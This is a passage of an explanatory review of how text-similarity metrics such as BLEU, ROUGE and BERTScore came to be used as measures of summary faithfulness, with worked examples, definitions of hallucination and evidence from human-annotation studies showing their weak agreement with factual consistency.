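# Text-similarity metrics as measures of faithfulness: how BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore were used to judge factual consistency, and what failed

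## What the metrics compute and what faithfulness means

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are automatic metrics for machine-written text such as translations and summaries. Each compares the machine's output with a second text, normally one that a person wrote for the same task, and scores how similar the two are. BLEU (2002, built for translation) and ROUGE (2004, built for summarisation) count shared words and phrases. BERTScore (2019) compares the vectors that a language model assigns to the words. All three take little compute to run, which is a large part of their appeal.

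Researchers came to use these scores as evidence not only of a text's general quality but also that it is faithful to the document it reports, or that what it says is true. Later studies compared the scores with human judgments and found that they track those properties weakly. These findings concern the scores' construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. Faithfulness is such a phenomenon, or "construct". Nobody can measure it directly as they would a person's height, a comparison made in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

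### The source, the reference and four outputs

The *source* is the document or data that an output should report. The *reference* is a human-written example of the desired output or, in question answering, a short gold answer. The two can look very different in real datasets. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied hallucination using XSum, a dataset that pairs 226,711 BBC articles (the sources) with the single introductory sentence that a journalist wrote for each (the references).

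An invented example can do without that difference. Let the source and the reference both read "The court rejected the appeal on Monday", so that nobody can blame a misleading score on a bad reference. Four systems restate it:

- A: "The court allowed the appeal on Monday." This reverses the ruling.
- B: "Judges dismissed the challenge at the start of the week." This is the same news in other words, granting that the week starts on Monday.
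- C: "The court unanimously rejected the appeal on Monday." The source does not mention how the judges voted.
- D: "The court rejected the appeal." This drops the day and is otherwise exact.

A *reference-directed* score compares the output with the reference, and a *source-directed* score compares it with the source. Researchers normally use BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore as reference-directed scores, but the same formulas can compare the output with the source. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple baseline that uses any of the three to score a summary sentence against every source sentence, then takes the average or the maximum.

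### BLEU

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. BLEU is built on precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with one correction: each n-gram in the reference can match only once. Output B contains "the" three times and the reference contains it twice, so only two of the three count. This is "clipping". Write $c_{\text{out}}(w)$ and $c_{\text{ref}}(w)$ for the number of times an n-gram $w$ occurs in the output and in the reference. The clipped precision is then

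$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{w}\min\big(c_{\text{out}}(w),\,c_{\text{ref}}(w)\big)}{\sum_{w} c_{\text{out}}(w)}$$

The usual version, BLEU-4, takes the geometric mean of the precisions for $n = 1$ to $4$ and multiplies it by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\big)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output in words and $r$ is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could get perfect precision by writing only two or three words that are likely to appear in the reference.

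Output A and the reference both have seven words, so the penalty is 1. Six of output A's seven words match the reference, as do four of its six word pairs ("the court", "the appeal", "appeal on", "on Monday"), two of its five triples and one of its four quadruples. The product of these fractions is $\frac{6}{7}\cdot\frac{4}{6}\cdot\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{1}{4} \approx 0.057$, and its fourth root is about 0.49. Output B shares no word pair with the reference, so $p_2$ is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero.

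Every n-gram in output D occurs in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. But D has only five words and the reference has seven, so the brevity penalty reduces its BLEU score to $e^{1-7/5} \approx 0.67$.

In practice, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, so one sentence without a matching four-word sequence does not make the overall score zero. For single sentences, they tend to use a smoothed variant that avoids zeros. The figures here are unsmoothed.

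### ROUGE

ROUGE-N counts the same clipped matches. In its original form it divides them by the number of n-grams in the reference, which gives recall: how much of the reference did the output reproduce? Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, still describe it that way. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, describe the most common variant as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With $M$ matches this simplifies to

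$$\text{ROUGE-N (F1)} = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{out}} + N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where the denominator adds up the n-grams in the two texts. The choice changes the numbers, since B has a ROUGE-1 recall of 2/7, or 0.29, and an F1 of 4/17, or 0.24.

ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A, this is "the court … the appeal on Monday", which has six words, so precision and recall are both 6/7. For B, it is "the … the".

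| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "allowed the appeal" | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.49 | no |
| B: "Judges dismissed the challenge" | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | yes |
| C: "unanimously rejected" | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.59 | no |
| D: day left out | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.67 | yes |

A low overlap score for B is unsurprising, because B was written to avoid the reference's wording. D's score is more informative. D consists entirely of words from the reference and contains no error, yet its ROUGE-1 is lower than that of the sentence that reverses the ruling. This is because leaving out the day removes two matching words, while reversing the ruling removes only one.

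Wang and colleagues argue that these metrics fail because they weigh all n-grams equally, although a small fraction of them carries most of the meaning. In their example, inserting "not" into "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" adds only one word but reverses the meaning. They also object that a summary can be worded acceptably in very many ways, while most datasets supply only one.

### BERTScore

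Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to credit paraphrases that exact word matching misses. In their example, BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" as a match for the reference "people like foreign cars". BERTScore replaces exact matching with degrees of similarity between tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pretrained language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, turns each token into a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

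The matching is greedy. Each token takes its most similar counterpart in the other text, even if another token has already taken the same one. Let the reference have $k$ tokens with vectors $u_1,\dots,u_k$ and the output $l$ tokens with vectors $v_1,\dots,v_l$, all scaled to length 1, so that the dot product of two vectors is their cosine. Recall, precision and F1 are then:

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j}\,(u_i\cdot v_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l}\max_{i}\,(u_i\cdot v_j) \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

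This is a clear improvement for output B, because "dismissed" can now match "rejected" and "challenge" can match "appeal", each with a similarity below 1. But output A scores high. Six of its seven tokens match identical tokens in the reference with a similarity close to 1. The seventh, "allowed", pairs with the most similar token, most plausibly "rejected". If that pair has similarity $s$ and the other six count as 1, the precision is $(6+s)/7$, which is 0.86 when $s$ is zero and 0.96 when $s$ is 0.7. The value of $s$ is unlikely to be near zero, because BERT learns its vectors by predicting missing words from their context, and "allowed" and "rejected" fit the same gap.

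Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting by inverse document frequency, which gives rare words such as "rejected" more influence than common ones such as "the". The weight of a token $w$ is minus the logarithm of the share of the $M$ reference sentences that contain it. This helps somewhat with A, but it doesn't change the similarity between the two opposed verbs.

Raw BERTScores also cluster near the top of their range, so a raw score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the text matched, and it is not comparable to a ROUGE score of 0.75. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues estimate a floor $b$ by averaging the score over a million pairs of unrelated sentences, and report $(R-b)/(1-b)$ instead of the recall $R$. They rescale precision and F1 the same way. Rescaling does not change the ranking of systems.

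### BLEURT and BARTScore

Two later metrics do not use hand-written matching rules. For *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained BERT to predict the rating a person would give an output when shown the reference. Human ratings are scarce, so they first trained the model on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences, each paired with its original. They altered the sentences by filling in masked words, translating them into another language and back, and dropping words. The training targets for this first stage included each pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, and an estimate of whether one sentence entails the other. BLEURT scores an output against the reference without using the source.

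Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, needed no human ratings. Their score is the log-probability that BART, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, assigns to a text $y$ given a text $x$:

$$\text{BARTScore} = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Yuan and colleagues weight all tokens equally. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. What the score measures depends on which texts are used as $x$ and $y$. Yuan and colleagues call it precision from reference to output, recall from output to reference, and "faithfulness" from source to output. Unlike BLEURT, the source-to-output version uses the source, but it still measures how predictable the wording is. In the court example, "allowed" should be improbable given a source that contains "rejected", so output A loses on that one token. The paraphrase in B is mildly improbable at nearly every token,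 so its total could easily be lower than A's.

### Faithfulness, factual correctness and hallucination

An output is *faithful* to its source, or "factually consistent" with it, if the source supports every claim in the output. An output is *factually correct* if its claims are true, whether or not the source supports them. An output can have one property without the other when the source is wrong or omits the relevant fact. If the newspaper made a mistake and the court actually allowed the appeal, output A would be factually correct but unfaithful, and output D would be faithful but false.

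Researchers do not reliably distinguish "faithfulness", "factuality" and "consistency". Yuan and colleagues define "factuality" as containing only statements that the source entails, which is what faithfulness means. They also relabel the "consistency" ratings of an earlier dataset as "factuality" to match.

Maynez and colleagues call a summary hallucinated if any span of it lacks support in the input document. Paraphrases do not count, and neither does anything a reader could infer from the document. They divide hallucinations in two:

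- An *intrinsic* hallucination misstates the source, using material that is in it. Output A is one.
- An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that the source does not contain, like "unanimously" in output C.

Maynez and colleagues' running example is an article about Zac Goldsmith winning a party's nomination for mayor of London. One system began its summary "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but never confirms that he had held it, so they class this hallucination as intrinsic. Another system placed the election in 2016. The article never gives the year, so "2016" is extrinsic. The year is also correct, which makes it what they call a *factual hallucination*. If the judges in the court example did vote unanimously, output C contains one too.

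Maynez and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a factual hallucination is a fault. They favor tolerating it if the added knowledge is accurate and improves the summary. The answer affects any test of a metric, because annotators will mark "2016" as an error under strict instructions but not under lenient ones.

The definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" also vary slightly. Huang and colleagues use "intrinsic" only for content that the source contradicts, and "extrinsic" for content that it neither confirms nor contradicts. Under these definitions, the phrase about Khan would seem to move from intrinsic to extrinsic, since the article neither confirms nor denies it.

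When language models began answering questions without a source document, people started using "hallucination" for false statements in general. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) illustrate the resulting disagreement with a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a question-answering researcher might not. Liu and colleagues propose that every definition assumes a reference world that determines what is true, a view of that world that the model can observe, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. They count an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world.

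This definition clarifies a good deal, but it handles additions awkwardly. The source doesn't establish whether the ruling was unanimous, so the claim that it was is unknown rather than false, and the definition doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations. Output C would count as a hallucination only if the evaluator also stipulated that the source is complete, as Liu and colleagues do in their summarisation example.

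Some recent work redefines the terms. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use "extrinsic hallucination" for content that is inconsistent with the model's training data. By their definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date, not hallucinating. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps the source-based meaning of intrinsic and extrinsic and adds another pair, factuality and faithfulness hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition a benchmark's designers choose shapes what it measures. The source-based sense is the useful one for summaries, because they can be checked against a source document.

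Faithfulness in that sense depends on which text is the source, but an F1 score does not, because swapping the texts only exchanges precision and recall. The plain court sentence and the version with "unanimously" have a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.93 whichever is the source, even though adding the word is unfaithful and dropping it is faithful. Precision does distinguish these cases, at 0.88 for adding the word and 1.00 for dropping it. However, the sentence that reverses the ruling has a precision of 0.86, barely below that of the sentence that adds an adverb.

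### Reading the agreement statistics

A *meta-evaluation* tests whether a metric tracks faithfulness by measuring how well its scores agree with human judgments of the same outputs. Researchers can compute this agreement at the *summary level*, over individual outputs, or at the *system level*, over each system's average scores. The same metric can show quite different agreement at the two levels.

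Pearson's correlation $r$ measures how closely the pairs of scores and ratings lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 corresponds to 4%. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's computed on ranks, so it measures only whether higher scores go with higher ratings. Maynez and colleagues follow a convention of calling absolute Spearman values up to 0.19 very weak, 0.20 to 0.39 weak and 0.40 to 0.59 moderate. Some papers, including Wang and colleagues', print correlations multiplied by 100.

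When human judges label each output as faithful or unfaithful, many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faithful output scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a metric that scores every faithful output above every unfaithful one gets 1.

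With faithful sentences coded as 1 and unfaithful ones as 0, ROUGE-1 scores for the four court sentences have a Pearson correlation of −0.65 with faithfulness and a Spearman correlation of −0.89. ROUGE-1's AUROC is 0, because both unfaithful sentences score above both faithful ones. BLEU-4's AUROC is 0.5. These sentences were invented, so they show that such a ranking is possible but not how often it happens with real systems.

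Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if each handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Say that two annotators each call 80 of 100 summaries faithful and agree on 84 of the 100. Chance alone would give $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, so kappa is $0.16/0.32 = 0.5$, a good deal less impressive than 84%. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that allows for more than two annotators, reads in much the same way. Wang and colleagues report alphas of 0.51 and 0.34 for judgments of factual consistency on two news datasets, which they describe as "moderate" and "fair" agreement. Noise of that size in the human labels also limits how high any metric's correlation with them can go.

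## How similarity scores came to stand for factual consistency

A metric's correlation with human ratings is evidence only about what the judges rated. The papers that introduced BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all compared the metrics with human ratings and reported good agreement. But the judges rated translation quality, how much of a human summary's content a machine summary covered, or how machine captions compared with human ones, and none of these ratings measured factual errors separately.

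### What the judges rated

Papineni (2002) described BLEU as a "cheap, fast, and good" way to evaluate translations, and took single-word matches to reflect adequacy (how much of the content comes across) and longer matches to reflect fluency. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) summarises the first evidence for BLEU. Its ranking of five Chinese-to-English systems matched that of human judges, and its scores could distinguish human translations from machine ones.

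Judges measured adequacy against a reference translation rather than the source, so it differs from faithfulness, though the two seem close in meaning. NIST, the US standards institute, ran annual evaluations of translation systems, which also served to check BLEU's rankings. Its judges were English speakers who worked without the Arabic or Chinese originals. They compared each translated sentence with an English reference and rated how much of the reference's meaning it expressed, from 1 for none to 5 for all. Output C from the court example, "The court unanimously rejected the appeal on Monday", expresses everything in its reference, so on the wording of this scale it deserves a 5, even though nothing supports "unanimously".

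ROUGE has a similar history. Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), tested it against human scores from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a NIST-sponsored evaluation of summarisation systems. For each unit of a human-written summary, judges estimated how much of its content the machine summary covered. Lin then correlated each system's average coverage score with its average ROUGE score. For 100-word summaries of single documents, with one reference each, ROUGE-2 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.84 over the twelve systems of 2001 and 0.99 over the fourteen of 2002. The results were less stable for summaries of several documents. On the 100-word summaries of 2001, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of only 0.48, rising to 0.86 when Lin removed common words such as "the".

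Coverage is a form of recall, and so was ROUGE as Lin defined it for DUC. Output C contains all seven words of the reference, so it scores 1.0 on the original ROUGE-1 and would have received full marks from a coverage judge, even though it also contains an invented word. The length limits at DUC provided some protection, because an invented sentence in a 100-word summary takes the place of a real one. Extractive systems also have few opportunities to invent anything because they copy their sentences from the source, but abstractive systems write their own and have many.

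Lin knew that word matching could miss a reversal of meaning. With "police killed the gunman" as the reference, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the pair "the gunman" with it. Lin used this example to argue for ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order and gives the two sentences 0.75 and 0.50. This is an improvement, but the second sentence still gets half the maximum score despite reversing who killed whom.

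Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the outputs of 351 translation systems and 12 image-captioning systems. For captions, they compared its scores with how often people judged a system's caption to be at least as good as a human one, or could not tell the two apart. The closest they came to a factual test was measuring how well each metric separated true paraphrases from sentence pairs in which swapped words change the meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore had an AUROC of 0.69, while ROUGE-L and BLEU were close to chance at 0.54 and 0.53. On ordinary question pairs, all three scored between 0.71 and 0.76.

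For BLEURT, Sellam and colleagues used three years of translation ratings from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They added ratings of the semantics, grammar and fluency of sentences that nine systems had written from structured data. The semantics ratings probably come closest to measuring faithfulness, since the data acts as a source. Sellam and colleagues mention that researchers could tune a learned metric to measure faithfulness, but they did not do so. They found that including BLEU and ROUGE among BLEURT's early training targets lowered its agreement with the 2017 translation judges.

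COMET, another learned metric, also comes from translation. According to Yuan and colleagues, it uses human judgments to tune its parameters.

BARTScore is the exception among these metrics because Yuan and colleagues tested it for factuality. One dataset had 373 source sentences, each with a correct and an incorrect summary sentence. Another had 474 summaries in which annotators had marked each sentence as correct or incorrect. For these tests, they used the version of BARTScore that measures how likely the output is given the source.

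### From coverage to overall quality

The use of ROUGE as a measure of summary quality, not only coverage, began in Lin's own paper. Lin validated ROUGE against coverage scores, but introduced the test with the intuition that a good measure should give good summaries good scores. Lin concluded that ROUGE "could be used effectively in automatic evaluation of summaries", without restricting the claim to coverage.

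By 2019, ROUGE was the default score for summarisation. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers trained many models on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with highlights as reference summaries, and evaluated them with ROUGE. Some studies added human ratings of relevance and fluency, but neither ROUGE nor those ratings explicitly measured factual consistency. Huang and colleagues (2021) also complained that most evaluation tools measured a summary's quality by its overlap with the reference and neglected its facts.

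The ROUGE-1 scores that Kryściński and colleagues collected for thirteen systems ranged from 39.5 to 41.6 out of 100. A baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article scored 40.2, higher than five of the systems. Such a baseline can hardly misreport the article, whereas an abstractive system can, but ROUGE does not measure this difference. A researcher who ranked the systems by ROUGE would have learned which ones best matched the highlights, but not which ones made things up.

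### From the reference to the source

Researchers then applied the same formulas to summaries and their sources. Huang and colleagues credit Durmus and colleagues (2020) with the idea of scoring each summary sentence against the source as a simple measure of factual consistency. Researchers usually treated these scores as baselines for purpose-built methods to beat.

Scoring summaries against the source fixed a real problem, because a score computed against a reference does not use the source. However, the earlier validation did not apply to the new scores. Lin's correlation of 0.99 was for coverage, and it used system averages of scores computed against references. A score for how faithful a single summary is to its source differs in all three respects, so it needed separate validation.

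There was little evidence that similarity metrics could measure factual consistency. Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to their knowledge, no earlier research had shown that matching metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore could assess factuality. They overlooked some experiments from 2020, including those of Durmus and colleagues, which Huang and colleagues cite. Even those experiments came sixteen years after ROUGE and eighteen after BLEU.

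Researchers began using BERTScore for summarisation almost immediately. Zhang and colleagues had presented it as "task agnostic", and by 2019 they could cite one group that had used it to train a summarisation system and another that had used a version of it to evaluate abstractive summaries. They had originally validated it on two tasks, translation and captioning, neither of which involves deciding what to leave out of a long document.

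In translation, researchers drew conclusions from low scores instead. Katherine Lee and colleagues (2018) inserted an extra word into a source sentence and counted the new translation as a hallucination if its BLEU score collapsed. Later researchers adopted versions of this test. It is a reasonable way to detect a severe failure of neural translation systems, in which the output is unrelated to the source, but it is a poor general definition of hallucination. Output A, which reverses the court's ruling, has a BLEU score of 0.49 and would pass. Output B, the faithful paraphrase, has an unsmoothed score of zero, so a system that switched from the reference's wording to B's would be counted as hallucinating.

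The test also depends on using BLEU to score single sentences. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that BLEU's designers meant it for large documents with several references, but scoring single sentences against one reference had become very common.

Question-answering researchers took the idea furthest. They labeled an answer correct if its similarity to a reference answer, as measured by ROUGE, passed a threshold, and incorrect if it did not.

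| Metric | Original purpose | What the first judges rated | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (2002) | Quick comparison of translation systems | Translation quality | Falls in BLEU as a sign of hallucination (2018); overlap with the source as a faithfulness score (2020) |
| ROUGE (2004) | Comparing machine summaries with human ones | Coverage of a human summary | Default score for summary quality (by 2019); overlap with the source as a faithfulness score (2020); threshold for correct answers |
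| BERTScore (2019) | Similarity in meaning to a reference | Translation and caption quality | Training and evaluating summarisation systems (2019); similarity to the source as a faithfulness score (2020) |

### Early warnings

Most of these later uses came after warnings about BLEU. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues argued that a higher BLEU score was neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation.

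They showed that it was not sufficient by counting how many different sentences would get the same score. BLEU takes word order into account only through matching n-grams, so wherever two neighbouring words don't form a matching pair, one can cut the sentence and shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A sentence of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs therefore has at least

$$(k-b)!$$

orderings that score about as well as the original. Their example was a flawed translation about a prisoner, which begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and then leaves out a verb on the way to Miami. Counting punctuation, it has 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs, which gives $8! = 40{,}320$ orderings, most of them gibberish. For some sentences from one of the best systems in the 2005 NIST evaluation, the number exceeded $10^{73}$.

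BLEU also scores a harmless synonym and a fabrication the same if neither appears in a reference. A word that matches nothing in the references adds nothing to the score, so another unmatched word can replace it without changing the result. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" in the sentence about the prisoner with no effect on its score.

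Callison-Burch and colleagues also used the Arabic-to-English part of the 2005 NIST evaluation to show that a better translation did not need a higher BLEU score. The entry that human judges ranked first came sixth of seven in BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result, while the other six entries were fully automatic. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy across all seven entries, but 87% across the six automatic ones. So BLEU was informative when comparing systems of the same kind, but it underrated a better system of a different kind.

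One sentence from that evaluation shows how this could happen. In the reference, Kharazi, an Iranian official, would boycott a conference. The human-assisted entry translated this as "will not attend the conference", and two judges gave it 5 and 4 for adequacy. The system ranked second by BLEU produced a garbled sentence about Kharazi's "statements to the conference" that never mentions the boycott, and the judges gave it 3 and 2. Yet the garbled sentence matched 27 single words from the references, against 24 for the better translation, and the counts of longer matches were similar, so omitting the central fact had almost no effect on the score.

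Callison-Burch and colleagues then tested whether human editing was the only cause. They compared Systran, a rule-based translation program, with two statistical systems, and weakened one of the statistical systems by training it on a sixty-fourth of the data. The weakened system still had a slightly higher BLEU score than Systran. Three judges' ratings of the translations of 300 French sentences showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran.

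They still considered BLEU suitable for tracking gradual changes to one system, comparing systems with similar designs and tuning a system's parameters until a better metric came along. They advised against using it to compare very different systems, to detect improvements in aspects of translation that it models badly, or to monitor improvements that occur rarely in a test set. Factual errors would often fall into the last two categories, since a wrong name or a missing "not" may affect only one word in a hundred.

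In 2018, Reiter published a broader review, *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*. It used a method from medicine, in which researchers search the literature by fixed criteria instead of choosing the studies they know. Reiter searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found 34 papers that reported 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations. The review classed correlations of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and 0 to 0.70 as low. These cut-offs come from research on surrogate endpoints, measurements such as viral load that stand in for what patients care about, such as a longer life.

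Correlations were mostly medium or high only when BLEU was used to compare whole translation systems. They were poor for individual translations, and for natural language generation, such as writing text from data, they were poor for both whole systems and single texts. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported BLEU for its original purpose, helping developers of translation systems "weed out bad ideas from good ideas", but did not support using it outside translation, on individual texts, or as the main evidence for a scientific claim.

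Of the six correlations for other tasks, five were low. The sixth, from Yvette Graham's 2015 study of summarisation, was high. Kryściński and colleagues point out that Graham, like Lin, used DUC data, and that researchers had since begun developing and evaluating summarisation systems in a substantially different setting. Graham's result is therefore a reason not to dismiss BLEU for every kind of summary, but it provides little support for using BLEU to find fabrications in abstractive ones.

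Even within translation, BLEU's performance was hard to predict. Reiter listed ten years of WMT results for news translation between English and German. BLEU's correlation with human judgments ranged from 0.12 in 2008 to 0.90 in 2013 for German to English, and from −0.43 in 2009 to 0.83 in 2013 for English to German. Some of this variation may be due to small numbers of systems and changes in procedure, but a researcher using BLEU in a new setting could not have known which correlation to expect.

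Callison-Burch and colleagues were concerned with translation quality, and Reiter with usefulness and user satisfaction. Neither critique was about factual accuracy as such, but their conclusions still apply to the later uses. Anyone who calls a particular summary faithful because of its BLEU score is using BLEU outside translation and on an individual text, and Reiter found support for neither use.

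### Why the practice lasted

The best-documented reason for using similarity scores is that they are much faster than human evaluation. Lin estimated that even a simple human evaluation on the scale of DUC would take more than 3,000 hours. Zhang and colleagues scored a test set of 2,998 sentences in 5.4 seconds with a common BLEU program and in 15.6 seconds with BERTScore. Sellam and colleagues add that human evaluation is too slow for daily model development, when researchers may want to compare several versions in an afternoon. Callison-Burch and colleagues agreed, writing that automatic metrics made possible some research that nobody could otherwise do.

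Habit and shared standards also played a part. Researchers proposed at least four extensions of ROUGE that recognise synonyms or paraphrases, but Kryściński and colleagues report that none became popular enough to replace the original. In translation, Callison-Burch and colleagues report that researchers routinely claimed progress based on BLEU scores without showing any example translations, and that workshops ranked systems by BLEU, often without a manual check.

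Many researchers also tuned their translation systems to maximise BLEU, so the metric shaped the outputs it later scored. It also influenced which methods researchers pursued. Callison-Burch and colleagues suggested that some methods that had failed to raise BLEU might be worth re-evaluating with human judges, including attempts to identify which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses. Choosing the wrong sense can change what a sentence says, so preventing such errors could make translations more accurate with hardly any effect on BLEU.

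Finally, the studies that could have settled the matter were expensive. Reiter wanted researchers to compare BLEU with real outcomes, such as whether a system helps people perform a task better. Only one of the 34 papers had compared BLEU scores with any task outcomes, and all the correlations it reported were low or negative.

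## What human annotators found in outputs and references

In 2019, Kryściński and colleagues checked summaries for factual errors, which the usual evaluation did not do. They compared 200 news articles with summaries by randomly chosen abstractive systems, looking only for these errors, and found them in 60 of the summaries (30%). In one article, a teacher, Brady Olson, tackled a 16-year-old who had opened fire at a school. The summary says that Olson opened fire, even though nearly every word of that sentence comes from the article.

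They also asked people to rate 13 systems' summaries of 100 articles for factual agreement with the article, with five raters per summary. ROUGE-1 had a Pearson correlation of 0.08 with these ratings. Collecting more references did not raise the correlation, which was 0.03 with ten per article.

### Five hundred BBC articles

A year later, Maynez and colleagues ran a larger study on XSum. They sampled 500 of its BBC articles and, for each, collected the reference summary (the journalist's introductory sentence) and one summary from each of four systems. The systems were PTGen, a recurrent network that could copy words from the article; TConvS2S, a convolutional network; TranS2S, a Transformer trained from scratch; and BERTS2S, a Transformer that started from BERT's weights. All four predate today's large language models, so their error rates don't describe current systems.

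Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in each summary and classed them as intrinsic or extrinsic hallucinations, with strict instructions to ignore the summary's quality. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. In a second round, three annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the hallucinated system summaries were nevertheless true.

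| Summary by | ROUGE-1 | Hallucinated | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen | 30.0 | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 25.3% |
| BERTS2S | 38.4 | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 34.7% |
| Journalist (the reference) | 100 by definition | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | not rated |

BERTS2S has both the highest ROUGE-1 score and the fewest hallucinated summaries, so choosing by ROUGE would have selected the best system. Among the other three systems, hallucination rises with ROUGE-1, but their order means little because the differences between their ROUGE scores were not statistically significant.

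Over individual summaries, the similarity scores had little relation to faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues report absolute Spearman correlations:

| Correlation with | Entailment | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.044 |
| Truth | 0.264 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.027 |

The entailment score comes from a model that estimates whether the summary follows from the article. The question-answering score measures how often questions generated from the summary have the same answers in both texts. It did worst of all, partly because a hallucinated summary can lead to questions that are too easy. One system generated a summary in which a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question generated from it was what type of mine had collapsed, and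 the answer was "coal" in the article too.

The gap between 0.197 and 0.431 has two possible causes, which this experiment cannot separate. Entailment is a different kind of measure from word overlap, and it also used the article, while ROUGE and BERTScore used the reference.

Maynez and colleagues then used an entailment model to choose, for each article, whichever of the four systems' summaries was most probably entailed by the article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9% for BERTS2S alone to 31.5%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.42 to 35.93. A developer who used only ROUGE would have rejected the more faithful method. When they trained the entailment model further on their own annotations, the share rose slightly to 31.7%, and ROUGE-1 recovered to 37.31.

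These are modest gains, since more than two thirds of the chosen summaries were still unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues warn that a system could easily get a high entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails. They recommend combining the score with a reference-based measure such as ROUGE.

### When the reference is unfaithful

A system that reproduced the journalists' reference sentences exactly would get a perfect ROUGE score, but only 23.1% of its summaries on this dataset would be free of hallucination, a lower rate than for BERTS2S or PTGen.

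Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, explain that nobody wrote XSum's reference sentences as summaries. The makers of XSum took the first line of each BBC article as the reference and the rest as the source. A news story often gives the basic facts only once, at the top, so removing the first line leaves them unsupported, even though the journalist did not make them up. In one example, the reference says that the cyclist Katie Archibald won omnium gold at the European championships in Paris, but the remaining text, as Guo and colleagues print it, describes the race without naming the event or the city.

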